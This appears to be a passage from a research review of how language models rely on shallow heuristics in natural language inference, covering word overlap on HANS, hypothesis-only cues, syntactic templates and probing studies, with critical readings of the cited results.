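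Debiasing may make overlap more extractable by turning it into a cue for the opposite label. With the bias model from the earlier example and γ = 2, focal loss would give MultiNLI's 2,158 overlapping entailments a total weight of 22 and its 261 overlapping non-entailments a total weight of 236. High overlap would then mostly indicate non-entailment in the reweighted data, and a model would have to detect overlap to use that cue.

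Such a model would also score well on non-entailed HANS pairs without using their structure. Accuracy on the entailed pairs would reveal this, but Mendelson and Belinkov report results only for the non-entailed ones. They also probed the debiased models for nine linguistic properties, including tense, subject number and the depth of the parse tree. The properties were only slightly easier to extract than after ordinary fine-tuning, so the gains on HANS probably do not come from a much clearer encoding of syntax.

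Belinkov and colleagues tried to remove the bias from the encoder's vectors. They added a second classifier that predicts the label from the hypothesis's vector alone, and reversed its gradient before it reached the encoder, so the encoder learns to hide the cue that the classifier is learning to find. With strong enough settings, a model trained this way solved their task with the letter *c* perfectly.

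On real data the gains were modest. InferSent was trained on SNLI and tested on 12 other test sets, with settings chosen separately for each. Accuracy rose on nine, but by less than two points on eight of those. It fell by 1.75 points on the Hard part of SNLI, where a model that had stopped relying on cues in the hypothesis should have improved.

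## Heuristics in large generative language models

Most people who use current language models never fine-tune them. They write an instruction, and the model answers in words. A model used this way might not rely on the heuristics that made fine-tuned BERT fail on HANS, either because it did not necessarily learn the task from MNLI, where high word overlap nearly always means entailment, or because it has no small classifier head fitted to that dataset.

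### Scores on HANS and other inference tests

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, on five inference datasets. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Without a worked example in the prompt, they did poorly on all but one dataset. Adding one example raised their accuracy sharply. One example can hardly teach inference, so the models probably had trouble with the answer format, which required choosing a letter.

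The hardest dataset was Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool the strong models of the time. None of the six scored above 70% on its third and most difficult round.

The newest HANS score for a prompted model is from June 2025, in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025). GPT-4o, prompted without examples, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. Half the HANS pairs are entailed, so to reach 82% GPT-4o must have rejected at least 64% of the others. The fine-tuned BERT in the same paper averaged 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. A retest in *UNMASK* (2026) also gave 52% for BERT.

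A higher HANS score does not always mean better inference. When Min, Yang and Wein added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, so GPT-4o rejected both entailed and non-entailed pairs more often.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, provide the most recent scores on other inference tests, though not on HANS. They queried the hosted models in November 2026, and their ANLI figures average all three rounds:

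| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 91.3% | 75.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 90.6% | 61.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 87.0% | 51.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 80.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 88.8% | 77.9% |

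GPT-4o's MNLI score is almost ten points lower than the one reported in 2025, probably because the two teams used different prompts. Muse Glimmer's score is low because it predicts one label too often.

The labels also limit what we can learn from an MNLI score. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the pairs that the largest Llama got wrong and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one pair, the premise is that Cuba would not like being annexed, and the hypothesis is that annexing it is a great idea. The official label is "contradiction". Of 100 annotators, 69 agreed with that label and 31 chose "neutral", as the model had.

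Word overlap may still matter to large models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on inference pairs with metaphors tended to be lower when the premise and hypothesis had less word overlap. But accuracy was also lower for longer sentences, so the pairs with little overlap may simply have been harder.

### Fine-tuning without a classifier head

GPT-4o's advantage over BERT could come from its size, from its training data, or from the lack of a classifier head. An experiment by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, helps to isolate the head. They fine-tuned two generative models on a small part of MNLI and trained them to write the label as a response:

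| Model and training | MNLI, matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, contrastive | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, both models labeled almost all entailed pairs and most non-entailed pairs as entailment, so the bias toward entailment does not require a classifier head. Without HANS scores from before the fine-tuning, we can't tell whether fine-tuning on MNLI introduced this bias or failed to remove it.

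The contrastive method adds two statements to the training, one that describes the right principle and one that describes a misleading heuristic. Its loss is

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

L₀ is the ordinary loss on the correct label, L₊ is the loss when the right principle precedes the example, and L₋ is the loss when the heuristic precedes it. Minimizing L makes the correct label more likely after the principle and less likely after the heuristic. The test prompts contain neither the principle nor the heuristic. The method improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs by 8.3 points for Llama and 5.2 for Qwen, but both models still got about half of these pairs wrong.

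These results also bear on Delbari and Pilehvar's explanation that BERT's encoder separates HANS pairs correctly but its head draws the boundary in the wrong place. A generative model scores next words by multiplying its last vector by a large matrix with one row per vocabulary item. If each label is a single item, the choice among three labels depends on two differences between scores, as it does in BERT's head. Gao and colleagues left this matrix unchanged and trained only small additions to the layers below it, so any change that fine-tuning made to the answers must have come from changes to the vectors, not from a badly fitted head.

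Two other findings do depend on the head. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs differed partly because each started with a new random head. Kirichenko and colleagues could correct much of the reliance on negation by fitting a new head. A prompted model has no random head to vary between runs, but its score can change with the wording of the prompt.

### Cues in the hypothesis

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether prompted models can exploit the cues that annotators left in MNLI hypotheses. They deleted certain kinds of words and measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy survived:

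R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%, so a model that fell from 90% to 70% would keep 65% of its above-chance accuracy. With nouns removed from the input, the seven models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%), but it was the only reasoning model and was tested on only 400 items per dataset.

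The models might have seen MNLI during pretraining and recognized the damaged pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore had two other language models write new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text created after September 1, 2026. One set followed MNLI's instructions and examples. For the other, the instructions ruled out known cues such as negation in contradictions, a precaution that matters because model-written hypotheses can have stronger artifacts than human ones. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 without cues. The ranges below cover all the models tested:

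| | MNLI style | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 98% to 100% | 93% to 98% |
| Share kept without nouns | 50% to 75% | 37% to 57% |
| Share kept with only nouns and verbs | 42% to 59% | 62% to 74% |

The reversal in the last row is the most informative result. Removing the noun from "The doctor never danced" leaves "The never danced", which still contains the negation, while keeping only the nouns and verbs leaves "doctor danced", which does not. Every model did better on the MNLI-style pairs as long as words like "never" remained, and every model tested on the last condition did worse once they were removed. Memorization cannot explain this, because no model had seen the pairs.

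The hypotheses without cues are also longer, and most pairs had only one annotator. More importantly, deleting words shows what a model relies on when it has little other information. All eight models scored at least 93% on intact pairs without cues, so they don't need cues to draw these inferences. Srikanth and Rudinger reached much the same conclusion about RoBERTa.

### Familiar and believable hypotheses

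In 2023, McKenna and colleagues reported that large language models also judged entailment partly by whether the hypothesis was familiar from their training data. A model with this bias might judge that an unrelated premise entails "Paris is in France". The bias comes from pretraining, whereas the hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018 had to learn their cues from thousands of labeled pairs.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of an OLMo model for the text of inference pairs. They found about 70% of the premises from ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of MNLI's. Deletions reduced accuracy about as much on pairs whose premise appeared in the data as on other pairs. However, long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared in the data, so the search provides little evidence about familiar hypotheses.

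Their experiment on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, is closer to McKenna and colleagues' claim. On 1,519 yes-or-no questions, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models were most likely using biomedical knowledge. Using correct knowledge is not a fault, but a test of inference should measure whether the passage supports the answer.

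*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scores every answer twice, once against the syllogism's logical validity and once against the believability of its conclusion. "All doctors are lawyers, all lawyers are actors, so all doctors are actors" is valid but hard to believe. Six of 14 models scored above 95% on validity, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers matched validity 47.9 points more often than believability. Llama 3.2 3B favored believability by 14.5 points. By late 2025, the best models could answer without relying on plausibility, at least in syllogisms, whose fixed form makes it clear that only logic matters.

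### Sentence patterns as misleading cues

The overlap heuristic fails because it ignores sentence structure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied a different failure, in which a model responds to a grammatical pattern instead of meaning.

The paper defines a *syntactic template* as a sequence of part-of-speech tags. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. A template is spuriously predictive of a subject area, or domain, if it is much more common in that domain than in the data as a whole. A model that has learned this link may answer based on the template. In the paper's opening example, the nonsensical prompt "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template and still produces "France".

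A template contains less information than a dependency tree. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" have the same template, so a model could recognize templates from parts of speech and word order alone.

Shaib and colleagues controlled the link between template and domain by building a training set from Wikipedia facts that connect two entities, such as Paris and France. They gave each type of fact, such as country or occupation, its own template, worded neutrally so that no single word revealed the type. A country fact, for instance, reads "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 such examples, then asked them to supply the second entity.

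Four of the five test wordings keep the template. One of these repeats the training wording exactly, and the other three change the words. The fifth, a paraphrase, keeps the meaning and changes the template. Shaib and colleagues also gave each pair of entities a template from another domain. In the table, the first figure is accuracy with the pair's own domain and the second with another:

| Wording | Example for a country fact | 1B | 7B | 13B |
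|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 93%, 42% | 92%, 51% | 94%, 40% |
| Synonyms | is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 91%, 40% | 91%, 43% | 93%, 42% |
| Antonyms | is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 90%, 41% | 90%, 49% | 93%, 56% |
| Random words | operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 24%, 25% | 22%, 27% | 13%, 24% |
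| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between | 53%, 44% | 75%, 63% | 84%, 50% |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models linked syntax to domain, and that neither size nor instruction tuning prevented this. They also conclude that syntax can override meaning, since replacing words with antonyms barely lowered accuracy.

The data do not fully support the second conclusion. Substituting random words kept the same sequence of tags, but accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%, so the models must have needed familiar or sensible wording as well as the template. The antonyms are also a doubtful test, because to "lack a detachment" from something is roughly to be attached to it.

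The drop with another domain's template could also have occurred because the neutral words connecting two entities don't specify which fact to give, which left the template as the only sign of it in training. For example, "United Kingdom" produced the expected "London" with its own template, but the template for countries produced "England", which is also associated with the United Kingdom. The experiment shows that models readily learn to treat a template as a signal, but a sentence whose meaning clearly pointed to a different answer would better test whether that signal overrides meaning.

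For models whose training they did not control, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection that puts each task into a fixed set of prompts. They counted a prompt as in-domain for a given input if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if it did not. They then reworded both kinds. The table shows accuracy with synonyms, in-domain first, on a sentiment dataset and on a version of SNLI:

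| Model | Sentiment140 | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85%, 48% | 61%, 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33%, 33% | 84%, 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100%, 44% | 53%, 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69%, 36% | 44%, 21% |

This comparison would produce a drop in any model that is sensitive to wording, because it compares slight variations of prompts that worked with variations of prompts that failed. A test using random words with the same tags should show whether syntax causes the drop. For OLMo 2, the only one of the four models known to have trained on these datasets, the drop almost disappears in that test (15% and 14% on Sentiment140, 33% and 31% on E-SNLI). Some samples also look tiny, since GPT-4o-mini's scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of an eighth or a ninth, as they would be with eight or nine prompts. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because nobody outside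 the companies knows whether those models trained on FlanV2.

In a related finding on math, *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) reports that models failed more often on simple problems with complex sentence structure, and that rephrasing helped. It attributes the errors to the surface form triggering the wrong solution method. Complex sentences may also be harder to parse, in which case the models would be failing to recover structure rather than misusing it.

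The synthetic experiment still shows, as HANS could not, that a heuristic can itself depend on grammatical information. To respond differently to two templates, a model has to encode some information about their grammar. A probe might detect that information, and researchers might count it as syntactic knowledge, although in this case it is part of the heuristic.

### Encoding and answers in large models

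Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used 100 everyday problems to compare what large models encode with what they answer. Each problem has a hidden constraint that rules out the obvious answer, and a second version in which the constraint does not apply. For example, when deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash around the corner, the short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there.

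Accuracy on the first version alone can mislead, as can accuracy on only one half of HANS. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88.6% of problems correctly with the constraint but only 60.4% without it, because it often followed the constraint after it had been removed. Across ten models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy by about one point with the constraint but lowered it by about 46 points without it. Writing out the reasoning therefore does not always remove a shortcut, and can replace one with another.

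For two models with public weights, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last input token's vector to tell the two versions apart. They tested it on problems it had not seen. They then copied that vector from a prompt that states the constraint outright into the run on the original prompt, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer moved:

| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
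|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy with the constraint | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Model's accuracy without it | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Best probe | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Shift after copying, with the constraint | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |
| Shift after copying, without it | −0.84 nats | +0.03 nats |

A shift of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 590. In Qwen3-14B, the copied vector had this effect only where the constraint applied, so it did more than carry over a fixed answer. The vector had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues conclude that both models encode the constraint but fail to use it when answering.

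The probe results only partly support the first half of that conclusion. The two versions of a problem differ in wording, so a probe could learn phrases that typically remove a constraint without representing what follows from them. A classifier trained only on the words would show how much of the 94.5% this explains. The negative result for GPT-OSS-20B is also limited to one token in one layer, and Li and colleagues note that copying several layers might have worked.

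The positive result in Qwen3-14B is stronger because it shows that the model can produce a vector that leads to the right answer but often does not do so from the original prompt. However, that vector came from a prompt that spelled out the constraint, whereas Delbari and Pilehvar found the information already present in the vectors of the pairs that BERT got wrong.

So a model can probably encode information that its answer doesn't reflect, even without a fine-tuned classifier head, but this evidence concerns practical reasoning. For syntax, the evidence from generative models still comes from separate studies. Kumon and Yanaka found grammatical mechanisms that affect word predictions in Pythia and Gemma 3, and Gao and colleagues found overlap errors in Llama and Qwen. Researchers could connect the two findings by taking the role-reversal experiment that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed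 for inference models and running it on a prompted model.
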